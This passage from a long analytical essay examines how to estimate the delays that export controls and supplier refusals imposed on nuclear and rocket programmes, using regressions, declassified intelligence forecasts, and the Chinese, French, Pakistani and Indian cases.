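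When an event is rare, a useless model can still be highly accurate. Kroenig's main sample has 5,901 country-years and at most nine acquisitions of the bomb, so a model that always predicted "no bomb this year" would be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time. It is more useful to compare how well the model identifies the few acquisitions with and without a variable such as sensitive assistance.

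Assistance may have an effect even though the models predict poorly. It could double every programme's chances while wars, leaders and luck still explained most of the variation. But to estimate how long refusal would delay a particular state, an analyst also has to know how that state would have fared with supplies, and Bell found the models weak on this sort of question.

### When suppliers were refusing

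The regressions do not show in which years suppliers were refusing anything. Scholars disagree about the main organisation involved, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was created in 1975. Gheorghe describes it as a highly effective cartel, but Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, used newly opened British archives to argue that it was incomplete until the 1990s.

The group's members soon agreed on a list of nuclear equipment that they would export only under safeguards, and agreed to use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They did not agree to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, because France refused. As Stewart recounts, the Carter administration then turned to a separate international study of reprocessing, and France opposed further meetings. After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

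| Period | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Safeguards | Dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1975 | Suppliers competed to sell | Mostly each supplier's choice | No common nuclear controls |
| 1975–77 | Members agreed to use restraint | On the exported item | Raised but not settled |
| 1978–90 | Restraint continued without meetings | On the exported item; some members required more | Each country decided |
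| From 1992 | Restraint continued, with few sales | On all the buyer's nuclear facilities | Common list |

Pakistan was buying during the gap. By 1976, Britain had learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, devices that control the electricity supply to a motor. Many ordinary machines use them, but a centrifuge needs a type that runs at high frequency. Britain had no working forum for asking every supplier to refuse. It asked manufacturers to stop selling, and in October 1978 a British trade official reluctantly accepted export controls on inverters. Britain then approached five countries that it believed made them and six more that might. It did not approach the Soviet bloc, partly because it feared Moscow would use the issue to draw Pakistan closer. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

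The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gheorghe counts sales of entire facilities and leaves out trade in components. Her data can show that the market for complete plants shrank after 1975, but not whether Pakistan had trouble buying parts. She also treats each country as a single seller, reasoning that firms need official approval to export nuclear technology. That assumption does not fit the inverters, which were ordinary industrial goods.

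Gheorghe and Stewart differ more directly on the 1990s. Gheorghe writes that members agreed then to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, whereas Stewart writes that they could agree on nothing stronger than a policy of restraint. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, credits the group with avoiding geopolitical confrontation for its first twenty years. The group held no full meeting for thirteen of those years, which made confrontation easier to avoid.

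The count of new nuclear states fits either account. Gheorghe counts seven from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014. At the first period's rate, the expected numbers would be 3.7 in the second period and 5.6 in the third. If that rate is exact, chance alone would produce two or fewer in the second period about 28 per cent of the time, and one or none in the third about 2 per cent. The low count after 1990 is therefore harder to attribute to chance, and it came after the group had resumed its meetings and agreed its dual-use list. But the Cold War had also ended, which removed some governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

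The common dual-use list covers only the last nine years of Kroenig's data, and all nine bombs came earlier. His unassisted programmes therefore succeeded when a state without a patron could still buy many of its parts on the open market. A coalition that also refused to sell the parts would probably cause a longer delay than the loss of a patron did, but his hazard ratio cannot be used to calculate how much longer.

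## Declassified intelligence estimates as the baseline

Governments have declassified some of their intelligence agencies' forecasts of when other countries would get nuclear weapons, and these offer another way to fill in the missing date. The analyst finds a forecast that an agency made before suppliers began refusing a particular country, treats the forecast date as T(not denied), and subtracts it from the date when the country reached the milestone.

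Forecasts have some advantages over averages and regressions. The forecasters were writing about the country in question, often with secret information about its plants and staff, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a duration from other countries' programmes. The forecasters also wrote before anyone knew the outcome, so they couldn't adjust their dates to fit it.

However, the subtraction gives the true delay only if the forecast was right about a world without denial. If F is the forecast date, then

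T(denied) − F = D + [T(not denied) − F]

and the bracket is the forecasters' error. Suppose a programme would have produced a bomb in 1983 with free access to supplies and produced one in 1987 under denial, a delay of four years. If the agency had forecast 1980, the subtraction would give seven years. If it had forecast 1990, the answer would be minus three.

### The Soviet bomb

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were wrong by years. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies at the end of the Second World War thought 1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Subtracting the forecast date from the actual date would imply that American secrecy about its methods delayed the Soviet bomb by minus four years, meaning that it brought the bomb forward by four. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project,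 predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. Counted from 1945, his forecast would make the delay minus sixteen years.

Nobody would believe either figure, and the obvious explanation is that the forecast dates were too late. A forecast four years too early would be just as wrong, but an analyst might well believe the resulting estimate, which would overstate the delay by four years.

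The forecasters were also predicting how long the Soviet Union would take without American help. If they had been right, the Soviet bomb would have arrived in 1953, and subtracting the forecast date from the actual date would have given a delay of zero, however long secrecy had delayed the Soviet programme.

Groves relied on what American industrialists told him about Soviet factories. In June 1945, several of them gave a government committee their estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to copy the American plants:

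- Carpenter, the president of DuPont, allowed at least four or five years for a plant like Hanford, which made plutonium, if the Soviets already had the basic plans.
- Bucher, the president of Westinghouse, allowed at least three years to get an electromagnetic enrichment plant fully working, if captured German scientists helped.
- Rafferty, a vice-president of Union Carbide, allowed at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, another type of enrichment plant, if the Soviets had to work without American knowledge.

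Carpenter's estimate of four or five years was for a plutonium plant, and the first Soviet bomb did use plutonium. His estimate pointed to 1949 or 1950, and the test came in August 1949. But he meant it as a minimum, and he assumed that the Soviets had plans to work from. Soviet spies had obtained a good deal of American information. An analyst searching the American records for a baseline could have chosen 1949, 1953 or 1965.

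Houghton thinks Groves went wrong by assuming that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues in a later book that American nuclear intelligence succeeded against Germany and failed against the Soviet Union mainly because it was more centralised in the German case. Neither explanation involves what suppliers sold or refused to sell, yet the subtraction would attribute the whole error to suppliers.

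### What the forecasters assumed

Some forecasts already include the effect of controls. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares what American, British and West German intelligence wrote about India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. In a 1963 National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies jointly judged that India could free itself from existing controls in about two years and produce its first device two or three years after that, which puts the device in 1967 or 1968. An analyst who used those dates as T(not denied) would miss the two years the agencies attributed to the controls. Without controls, the same reasoning gives 1965 or 1966.

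Other forecasts describe a worst case, and almost any programme will look late by comparison. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of early work on the Soviet Union, describes a series of estimates from 1946 to 1952 that used "worst cases" to assess Soviet capabilities for attack. One estimate from the period credited the Soviet Union with 25 available bombs in 1950, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

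Forecasters may also give the earliest possible date rather than the most likely one. Schneider's *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2020) notes that the 1975 American estimate was explicitly meant to give the earliest dates by which countries could build a nuclear explosive. If the earliest possible date is five years away and the most likely date is nine years away, a programme that takes eleven years is six years late measured from the earliest date but two years late measured from the most likely one.

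The 1975 estimate also changed the milestone. Earlier estimates forecast which countries would acquire a nuclear weapon, but this one covered which could build an explosive device, as India had done the year before. The choice of milestone matters a great deal in India's case. In October 1964, American agencies thought India could produce about a dozen bombs for delivery by aircraft by 1970. By Bollfrass's account, India probably could not deliver a weapon until about 1990. That suggests a delay of twenty years, but the agencies were forecasting what India could do, and its leaders did not decide on an arsenal until 1989.

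To avoid this problem, agencies often counted from a decision to build the device. India formally resumed work on nuclear devices in 1972 and exploded one roughly two years later, in May 1974. The table shows those two years minus each forecast.

| Forecast | Time India would need for a first device | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate, 1963 | 2 to 3 years once free of controls | −1 to 0 years |
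| State Department, 1964 | 1 to 3 years from a decision | −1 to +1 year |
| British estimate, July 1965 | 12 to 18 months from a decision | 6 months to 1 year |
| American estimate, 1966 | within a year of a decision | at least 1 year |
| American estimate, 1972 | a few days to a year from a decision | 1 to 2 years |

The later forecasts are shorter partly because India had built more of what it needed by then. Even so, the analyst can make the same two-year project look a year early or two years late by choosing a different document. Counting from a decision also leaves out any effect denial had before 1972, while India was assembling its reactors and reprocessing plant.

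Schneider gives a more general reason why forecast dates were too early. When American analysts lacked good evidence of what a government wanted, they based their forecasts on what it could build. A senior American panel that reviewed the estimates in 1985 complained of "straight-line projections" from a country's recent technical progress to the date when it would have enough material for a bomb. Such projections ignore the difficulty of managing a whole weapons programme, which Hymans considers the main reason programmes fail. An analyst who uses one as the baseline will mistake delay caused by bad management for delay caused by supplier denial.

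### How often the forecasters were right

A few bad forecasts don't show that the agencies were usually wrong. A general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) explains that the standard solution is to check many such judgements together. A CIA estimator once tried this for National Intelligence Estimates on every subject and found it impossible. In the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, he reckons that scoring almost twenty years of them would mean reading at least 25,000 judgements.

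In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) identified 199 testable statements about foreign countries' nuclear intentions in American intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1966. He excluded another 54 because they used vague words such as "might" or "could". He counted a statement as correct if the agencies gave an event better than even odds and it happened in the period specified, or gave it worse than even odds and it did not happen. Close to 80 per cent were correct. The rate was 38.9 per cent in 1957 and 91.7 per cent in 1960, and Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

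Predicting fewer bombs does not fully explain the improvement. The success rates in Miller's online appendix imply that a forecaster who always predicted that a country would not seek or get the bomb would have been right 58 per cent of the time in 1957–58 and 64 per cent in 1960–66. The agencies were right 49 and 87 per cent of the time, so they did worse than this crude rule in the 1950s and much better in the 1960s.

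Their statements of certainty also became more reliable. Events they described as certain happened in 43 per cent of cases in 1957–58 and 94 per cent in 1960–66. An analyst choosing a baseline from 1958 could not have told from the wording that it deserved so much less trust than a later one.

Miller's results are encouraging about the agencies but are of little use for estimating delay. He graded forecasts of intentions, such as whether Sweden would seek a bomb, not forecasts of when engineers would finish one. The estimates also covered ten years by default, so a forecast that a country would start a weapons programme was correct whether it started in the first year or the ninth. An eight-year error, which would ruin a delay figure, would not count as an error in Miller's grading.

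When the agencies did give a more specific period, which is what a delay calculation needs, they were right much less often. Miller found that such estimates were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, after allowing for the date of the estimate and the characteristics of the country. A drop of that size would turn an 80 per cent success rate into 46 per cent. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 56 points.

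### Whether the forecasts came too early or too late

Researchers disagree about whether the agencies' estimates were usually too early or too late, so an analyst cannot be sure whether the subtraction overstates or understates the delay.

Montgomery examined American intelligence agencies' analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the agencies usually exaggerated. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, they overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried for a bomb, also reports that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, and attributes this mainly to the influence of policy. Schneider cites a 2014 article by Montgomery and Mount that reached the same view.

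Schneider graded 12 declassified estimates of how far nuclear weapons would spread worldwide and found that none got every country right. Eight strongly overestimated the number of countries that would seek or acquire them, three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors cancelled out.

Bollfrass came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In a Good Authority article on his archival study of American, British and German intelligence in the Cold War, he reports that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He puts American and British accuracy at well over 90 per cent. In its summary of the study, the Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others* also describes underestimates as more common than overestimates.

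| Researcher | What he graded | Period | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, as reported by Koch | American analyses of each country's capabilities | 1940s to 1990s | Too high for 9 of 16 countries |
| Schneider | The number of countries each worldwide estimate expected to seek or get the bomb | 1957 to 1991 | 8 of 12 much too high, 3 slightly too low |
| Miller | Single statements about intentions | 1957–58 | 18 false alarms, 4 misses |
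| Miller | The same | 1960–66 | 8 false alarms, 13 misses |
| Bollfrass | Assessments of each country's nuclear progress and aims | Since the 1960s | 10 underestimates for each overestimate |

The choice of period seems to explain a good part of the dispute. In counts calculated from the success rates in Miller's appendix, with the same grading rule throughout, there were more than four false alarms for every miss in 1957–58, but only about two for every three misses in 1960–66. Schneider's results change in the same way, since all three of his underestimates date from the 1960s. A study that begins in the 1960s therefore leaves out the years in which the agencies exaggerated most.

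The period can't account for everything, because Schneider finds that the agencies became alarmist again in the mid-1970s. In his view, the 1974 estimate predicted that several more countries would soon build arsenals, including Taiwan, which never did. Miller also graded a 1974 estimate as a check on his results and found 89 per cent of it correct.

Miller and Schneider can both be right about the same estimate. Suppose an estimate covers twenty countries and predicts that three will build a bomb, but only one of the three does. It is right about eighteen of the twenty countries, or 90 per cent, but it predicted three times as many new nuclear states as there were. Miller's measure gives the agencies credit for each country they correctly expected not to build a bomb. Schneider compares the predicted and actual totals, so those correct predictions don't offset the false alarms.

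Researchers also disagree about what happened, so they can grade the same forecast differently. In October 1964, American agencies thought it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. Schneider counts this as an overestimate because India had no intention of deploying an arsenal. Bollfrass judges a very similar CIA forecast from that December to have been correct. Hymans takes dates from Singh and Way that put the start of India's project in 1964, which would also make the forecast correct.

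American estimates of Argentina show that agencies can overestimate a country's nuclear intentions and still miss part of its programme. In 1982, American analysts wrote that Argentina was building a facility useful in practice only for making nuclear explosives. Schneider treats this as an exaggeration because Argentina never sought such explosives. By Bollfrass's account, American intelligence also missed Argentina's secret enrichment plant that year.

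Some grades may need revising as more evidence appears. In the summer of 2010, Montgomery counted North Korea among the overestimates and doubted American claims from 2002 that it had a developed enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall of centrifuges. This makes the claims harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove they were right when officials made them. Bollfrass counts North Korea as an underestimate.

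The ten-to-one ratio may also rest on few errors. If it holds only for the American and British assessments, and 90 per cent of those were correct, a hundred assessments would contain about nine underestimates and one overestimate. Reclassifying three of the underestimates as overestimates would reduce the ratio to six to four. In his study of India and Argentina, Bollfrass describes several overestimates of India, in the 1960s and after its 1974 test, though he finds that clear overestimates were a minority of all the judgements he reviewed.

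Differences in the period and the unit of measurement therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. To settle the rest, someone would have to grade the same documents from the 1970s and 1980s under each set of rules.

Even agreement on the direction of the estimates' error would not show how many years to correct them by. Schneider's overestimates mostly concern countries that never built a bomb, so these cases are censored, with no actual date from which to subtract the estimated one. American analysts expected Taiwan to have a bomb by the mid-1980s, for example, but American pressure interrupted its weapons work in the late 1970s and ended it in 1988, before it had produced one.

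### Alarming forecasts and refusals

Schneider considered whether alarming forecasts had been right when the agencies made them and had proved wrong only because governments acted on them. He reports that allowing for this did not change his results. But an analyst estimating delay wants to measure the effect of those government actions. If a country gets the bomb seven years after the forecast date, it may have been delayed by seven years, or the forecast may have been seven years too early, and the analyst can't tell which from the dates alone.

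Suppliers also look at the forecasts when choosing whom to refuse. After India's 1974 test, an American government study warned that as many as ten more states might acquire some nuclear weapons capability. Schneider links this warning to the American push for what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Individual export decisions depend on intelligence about how the buyer intends to use the goods.

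Subtracting the estimated duration from the actual one overstates the delay if suppliers refuse the programmes that look closest to a bomb. Suppose ten programmes would each take ten years whatever suppliers did, but an agency expects five to take six years and the other five to take fourteen. Suppliers refuse the five with the shorter estimates. All ten programmes finish after ten years, so the subtraction gives a four-year delay for the refused programmes, although the refusals had no effect.

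Policy can also influence the forecasts. Montgomery found that American analyses of North Korea seemed to follow policy closely and became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. Hostility that leads a government to tighten its controls may therefore also lead its analysts to forecast an earlier bomb.

One remedy would be to measure the agencies' usual forecasting error on programmes that suppliers did not refuse. If those programmes finished an average of two years after the forecast dates, and refused programmes finished seven years after, the analyst would attribute the remaining five years to refusal. This works only if the agencies forecast both groups equally well. Bollfrass found that they were typically less accurate about programmes that relied heavily on imports, although foreign purchases ought to be easier to follow. British and American intelligence watched A.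 Q. Khan buying equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. The baseline is therefore less reliable for import-dependent programmes, which are also the ones that refusal is most likely to delay.

### Forecasts of the effect of denial

An analyst can avoid the subtraction if the forecasters estimated the effect of denial themselves, as the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors did for countries X, Y and Z. The dates with and without denial then rest on the same assumptions, so an error that affects both equally cancels out.

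Groves made a rough forecast of this kind. He had predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and in 1948 he told American magazine readers that it would need at least ten even if the United States had sent Moscow the complete blueprints in 1945. Together, the two statements imply that keeping the blueprints secret would delay a Soviet bomb by up to ten years. The Soviet Union took four years, with some stolen information but not the complete blueprints. Secrecy could still have delayed the bomb, but hardly by ten years, because the whole programme took less than half that time.

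The 1963 estimate for India contains another such forecast, of about two years for India to become independent of controls. The forecasters assumed that India would formally break its agreements with suppliers before using safeguarded material for a bomb. India instead used plutonium from its Canadian-supplied reactor for the 1974 explosion, which it called peaceful and said did not violate the agreement. The two years were therefore an estimate of how long India would take to replace the controlled reactor, which it never had to do.

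American, British and West German analysts all expected India to respect the conditions on foreign supplies. British intelligence considered it possible that India would evade safeguards at the Canadian reactors, but removed that judgement before sharing the assessment with its closest intelligence partners. Anyone forecasting the effect of a refusal to sell chips would also have to judge whether a holdout would respect the conditions on chips it had already bought.

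A forecast about denial is also hard to check if the denial doesn't last. In December 1981 the United States banned exports of American equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. It extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms in June 1982, then lifted the sanctions that November. The ban lasted less than a year, so the pipeline's completion date cannot be used to test a forecast of the delay under a permanent ban.

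## Programmes whose supply was cut off midway

Suppliers sometimes help a programme for several years and then stop. By then the programme's engineers have usually drawn up a schedule that assumes the help will continue, and their planned date for the milestone can serve as an estimate of T(not denied). The engineers know their plants and staff better than a foreign intelligence agency does. This method comes closer to an experiment than any other because the planned and actual dates come from the same programme.

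The programme's records can also show which items went missing, who replaced them and how long that took, but outsiders see much less. American intelligence identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou in September 1959, and by early 1963 it could tell that the builders had made substantial progress. The estimate of the delay depends on when they did the work, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, it was unclear whether they had done most of it before Soviet help ended in mid-1960, gradually over the whole period or mainly in the last year.

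The weakness is that schedules slip without any denial, so the planned date is usually too early. The calculation has to allow for this:

D = (date reached − date planned) − s

The delay caused by a cutoff is the gap between the planned and actual completion dates, minus the slip the programme would have suffered with its supplies intact. Suppose planners expected to finish in 1980, the supplier stopped in 1977 and the programme finished in 1986. The gap is six years. If the programme would have slipped by two years anyway, the cutoff delayed it by four years, and if it would have slipped by six, the cutoff caused no delay. An analyst can try to estimate that slip from parts of the programme that never depended on the supplier, but a government that loses a supplier tends to move money and staff around, which changes the timing of those parts too.

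An interruption also shows only the effect of losing what the supplier had not yet delivered. A state that loses its supplier after receiving most of a plant is in a much better position than one that never had a supplier.

### China and the Soviet withdrawal

The Soviet Union stopped supplying China's bomb programme for reasons largely unrelated to its engineers' progress, which makes the case a better natural experiment than most. According to the Wilson Center history, China shelled an island held by Taiwan in 1958 without consulting Moscow. China then held back a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. Khrushchev began to think Mao too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons, and he was also negotiating a test ban with the West.

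Planners had set several dates before the break. In March 1957 the responsible Chinese ministry aimed to have a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962. An agreement of September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 for completing the individual projects. In June 1959 the Soviet leaders wrote that China was at least two years away from producing bomb material. They were arguing that withholding a model bomb for the time being would do no harm, so they had a motive to make the material sound far off.

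The withdrawal took more than a year. Moscow announced in that letter that it would not yet send the model bomb and its technical documents, then slowed deliveries and told its specialists to say less. By 23 August 1960 the last specialists had left the nuclear industry. Of thirty projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials.

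The enrichment plant was in better shape than most. JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American government translation of an official Chinese history, describes the plant's equipment as "rather complete" when the Soviet specialists left, but some important components were missing, and the specialists had burned or taken away technical data. At the plutonium reactor, builders had only dug the foundations and poured the concrete base. The ministry halted work on the reactor and concentrated on uranium.

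Chinese institutions then replaced the missing items one at a time. A survey begun in January 1961 found 1,395 problems at the enrichment plant. Workers replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks, while 81 industrial organisations in 22 cities supplied instruments and parts. The plant also needed uranium hexafluoride, the gas it was to enrich. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply the first batches, but in June 1960 it refused to hand over even the technology for making the gas.

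Chinese engineers responded to that refusal by building a crude stopgap plant as well as a full-size one. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, writes that a research institute near Beijing used two simple stoves, each two metres high, to make 18.5 tons of the gas by October 1963. The stoves supplied enough to start the enrichment plant's first machines in April 1963. The full-size gas plant delivered nothing until February 1964. Waiting for it would have delayed the machines' start by about ten months, so the stopgap kept the gas supply from holding up the programme.

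The loss of the model bomb may have mattered less than it seems. Soviet specialists had already lectured in China on the general physics and design of a 1951 bomb, though Moscow forbade them to discuss newer ones. Chinese physicists began their own design work in early 1960 and had a theoretical design by the end of 1962. Research teams did the calculations in shifts on hand calculators, then checked the results on a computer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

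China finished installing the enrichment equipment in November 1962, produced its first weapons-grade uranium on 14 January 1964 and tested a bomb on 16 October that year. The length of the delay depends on which of the earlier plans China would have met if supply had continued.

| Assumption about the programme with Soviet help | Weapons-grade uranium | First test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet leaders' earliest date for the material was right, and the test followed as soon as China had made a bomb core from it | June 1961 | October 1961 | 3 years |
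| Installation ended in December 1960, and the later steps took as long as they really did | February 1962 | November 1962 | 1 year 11 months |
| Installation ended in December 1961, and starting the plant took six months longer than it really did | August 1963 | May 1964 | 5 months |

The first row allows four months between producing the uranium and the test, because China made its first core in May 1964. The other two rows allow the actual nine months. The last row also adds six months because, according to the official history, Chinese engineers recalculated the start-up sequence and produced weapons-grade uranium six months ahead of the original plan. They might not have done this with Soviet specialists in charge and no deadline.

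Another five months' slip, which is easy to imagine, would remove the delay. China suffered a severe famine and economic crisis between 1959 and 1961, when builders at the weapons research base had to farm, hunt and fish for food. The 1958 timetable, which required China to complete its projects by 1960, was also failing before the withdrawal. Construction of the plutonium reactor began only in March 1959, though some of that slip may reflect Soviet foot-dragging, which started in late 1958. A fair range for the delay to the first test is therefore zero to three years.

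The expected withdrawal also sped up some of the work. In late 1959 the ministry hurried work on the enrichment plant so that its staff could learn from the Soviet specialists before they left. When the specialists said that getting the main building clean enough would take at least another month, more than 1,400 people cleaned it in 24 hours. This story comes from the official history, whose editors had every reason to celebrate self-reliance. Veterans of the programme have since published their own accounts, and Zhang has used them in a newer book to revise the standard history, according to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026), so some of these dates may change.

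The delay was longer for plutonium, which China had originally intended to use for its bomb. The suspended reactor did not start until October 1966, and a pilot reprocessing plant followed in 1968, six years or more after the date in the 1957 plan. China reached its first test quickly partly because it postponed the plutonium route.

Forecasts made after the withdrawal were much too pessimistic. Some foreign observers thought China would need twenty years to develop the bomb. In July 1959, soon after the Soviet letter, China's own leaders allowed eight years, and the ministry's version of the plan was to have bombs in stock by then. An analyst who took 1967 from that plan as T(denied) and subtracted the November 1962 date in the table would have estimated a delay of more than four years.

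### France and the American computers

Hand calculators were enough for much of the work on a first atomic bomb, but a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion reaction, requires far more calculation. In April 1964 President Johnson's administration adopted a policy of not helping France's nuclear forces, and it later refused to license the most powerful American computers for the French Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. The dispute centred on the Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world.

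France had no published timetable from before the refusal to use as a clean baseline. The closest substitute is President de Gaulle's 1966 demand for a hydrogen bomb test by 1968. France met that target with a successful test in the Pacific on 24 August 1968, so the delay measured against it was zero. However, de Gaulle set the target during the dispute, so it may already have allowed for slower computers.

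France mostly used equipment it already had in place of the computer it was denied. Its Atomic Energy Commission had received an IBM Stretch, the fastest computer of the previous generation, before the refusal. In 1966 the government also launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a French computer industry, but it came too late to do much for the 1968 test.

Besides a computer, the physicists lacked a workable way of using the fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel. They did not settle on one until 1967, when a British scientist reportedly confirmed to them that it was right. Faster computers might have helped them reject bad designs sooner. But they could hardly have held the test before France opened its Pacific test site in July 1966, because its underground site in Algeria was unsuitable for an explosion of that size. The longest plausible delay is therefore about two years,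 and that assumes the lack of faster computers was the only thing holding up the work for all of that time.

### Pakistan and the French reprocessing plant

France agreed in the mid-1970s to supply Pakistan with a plant at Chashma that could separate plutonium from reactor fuel. Under American pressure, France began to back away in 1977 and made clear in 1978 that it would not complete the deal. By then French engineers had handed over much of the design, but Pakistan still lacked the specialised equipment and help it needed to finish a plant of that size.

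This interruption is harder to interpret than the Chinese one. The United States objected because it suspected that Pakistan wanted a bomb, so the refusal was not independent of the programme's aims. There is also no reliable planned date for a plutonium bomb. The plant was to be under international safeguards, and so was the reactor at Karachi that would have supplied its spent fuel. Pakistan would have had to break its commitments openly, evade the inspectors or build another reactor first.

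Pakistan had already started a replacement, its centrifuge project, before France withdrew, and it had working centrifuges by 1978. It built its first bomb by that route, in 1987 according to Jo and Gartzke.

The low estimate is zero, because Pakistan might never have risked diverting safeguarded fuel, in which case enrichment would still have produced the first bomb. At the high end, if France had finished the plant in about 1980 and Pakistan had used fuel from Karachi to make a bomb by 1982, the delay would have been five years, or eight using the 1990 date for the bomb programme's completion that Hymans takes from Singh and Way. Both high figures depend on an assumed opening date, which a large first-of-its-kind plant could easily have missed.

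Pakistan started its first unsafeguarded reactor, at Khushab, in 1998. If the French plant would have given it plutonium for weapons in the early 1980s, the plutonium route was more than fifteen years late. A supporter of the French cancellation could quote that figure accurately, but readers would probably mistake it for the delay to Pakistan's bomb.

### India and the Russian rocket engines

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which must both be kept extremely cold. It gets more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, which makes it valuable for the last stage of a rocket carrying heavy satellites to high orbits. In January 1991 India's space agency contracted with the Soviet trading organisation Glavkosmos for engines and the technology to make them. The United States argued that the transfer broke the rules of the Missile Technology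 Control Regime and imposed sanctions on both organisations in May 1992. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology.

India had hoped to fly the new rocket in the mid-1990s. Under a revised contract, Russia still sold India finished engine stages, but not the knowledge of how to make them. India began its own cryogenic project in 1994. The rocket first flew, with a Russian stage, in April 2001. A stage made in India failed on its first flight in April 2010, and another succeeded on 5 January 2014.

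If the original transfer would have led to a successful flight of the Indian-made stage in about 2000, a few years after the first launch with imported stages, the raw gap is fourteen years, which serves as the high estimate. Some of that gap has nothing to do with the technology. The rocket as a whole flew about five years late even with a purchased stage, though the sanctions and the new contract probably caused part of that delay. The 2010 failure added almost four more years, and engineers working from Russian drawings can have failures too. Subtracting both periods leaves a low estimate of five years.

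The project also lost time after Indian police arrested the scientist in charge of cryogenic work in late 1994, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. Export controls did not cause this delay, but it fell in the same years, so a comparison of planned and actual dates would attribute it to Russia's supply cutoff.

This evidence does not show how long the refusal delayed an Indian missile, although missiles were the stated reason for it. Cryogenic engines suit satellite launchers better than missiles, because crews have to load the fuel shortly before launch. India meanwhile developed long-range missiles with solid fuel, so the refusal may well not have delayed them at all.

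### Why the ranges differ so much

| Case | Milestone | Reached | Low delay | High delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | First atomic test | 1964 | 0 | 3 years |
| France | First hydrogen bomb test | 1968 | 0 | 2 years |
| Pakistan | First bomb by any route | 1987 | 0 | 5 years |
| India | First successful flight of its own cryogenic stage | 2014 | 5 years | 14 years |

The Indian figure is the largest, in large part because it measures the time until India made its own stage. The other three states could reach their goals by a different route or with a cruder substitute. India could import stages and fly them, but only its own engineers could meet its goal. A refusal delays mastery of a particular technology for longer than it delays the capability that the technology serves.

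The timing of a cutoff also matters. China already had most of its enrichment equipment in the building when the specialists left. If they had left in 1957, before the two countries agreed on help with nuclear weapons, their departure would surely have delayed the programme by more than three years. In their Wilson Center paper, Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, even though the withdrawal did not prevent the test. Kroenig counts China as an assisted state for the same reason. The Chinese range therefore measures the delay from losing the last part of a supplier's help, and is of little use for estimating the delay when a supplier refuses from the start.

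Four cases are too few to give a reliable average. They are also famous partly because the programmes eventually succeeded and their veterans wrote about it, so the table leaves out any project that stopped for good when its supplier withdrew.

### Koch on the effects of going slowly

These calculations assume that a supply cut affects the engineers' work but not the leaders' goals. Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist, questioned that assumption in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). She argues that supply controls have secondary effects, because when progress slows, leaders may choose a different technical route or reconsider whether to continue.

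Koch's book *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) develops the idea into a theory of whole programmes. As the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024) puts it, the path from the first choices to a deployed weapon can be halting and "full of secondary decision-points". Koch studies what makes leaders speed up or reverse at those points. According to the Keck Center at her college, domestic experts in scientific and military organisations can shape how a leader understands the drawbacks and benefits. For example, the nuclear agency may play down a setback that a sceptical army emphasises.

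The other influence is how much the outside world tolerates nuclear programmes. Koch divides the history into three periods, 1941 to 1964, 1965 to 1974 and 1975 onwards, each with tighter political and legal constraints than the last. China lost its supplier in the first period and Pakistan in the third, so their leaders would have faced different consequences for continuing even if both programmes had lacked the same equipment.

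Koch's approach depends on knowing what advisers told leaders in private, and the evidence for that is sometimes poor. In her account of the Soviet decision to speed up in 1942, for instance, an official suppressed the case against a bomb and Stalin remained unaware of dissent, but the two secondary works she relies on do not clearly support this. Her general point still holds, because the cases above show leaders making such choices.

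China's leaders switched their effort from plutonium to uranium after the Soviet withdrawal, and Pakistan built its bomb using uranium centrifuges after France cancelled the plutonium plant. After such a switch, the old schedule is no longer a sound baseline for estimating the delay, because it describes a route the programme no longer follows. The switch can also leave suppliers with less oversight. The French plant would have been large, visible and subject to inspection, whereas Pakistan's centrifuge programme had no inspectors.

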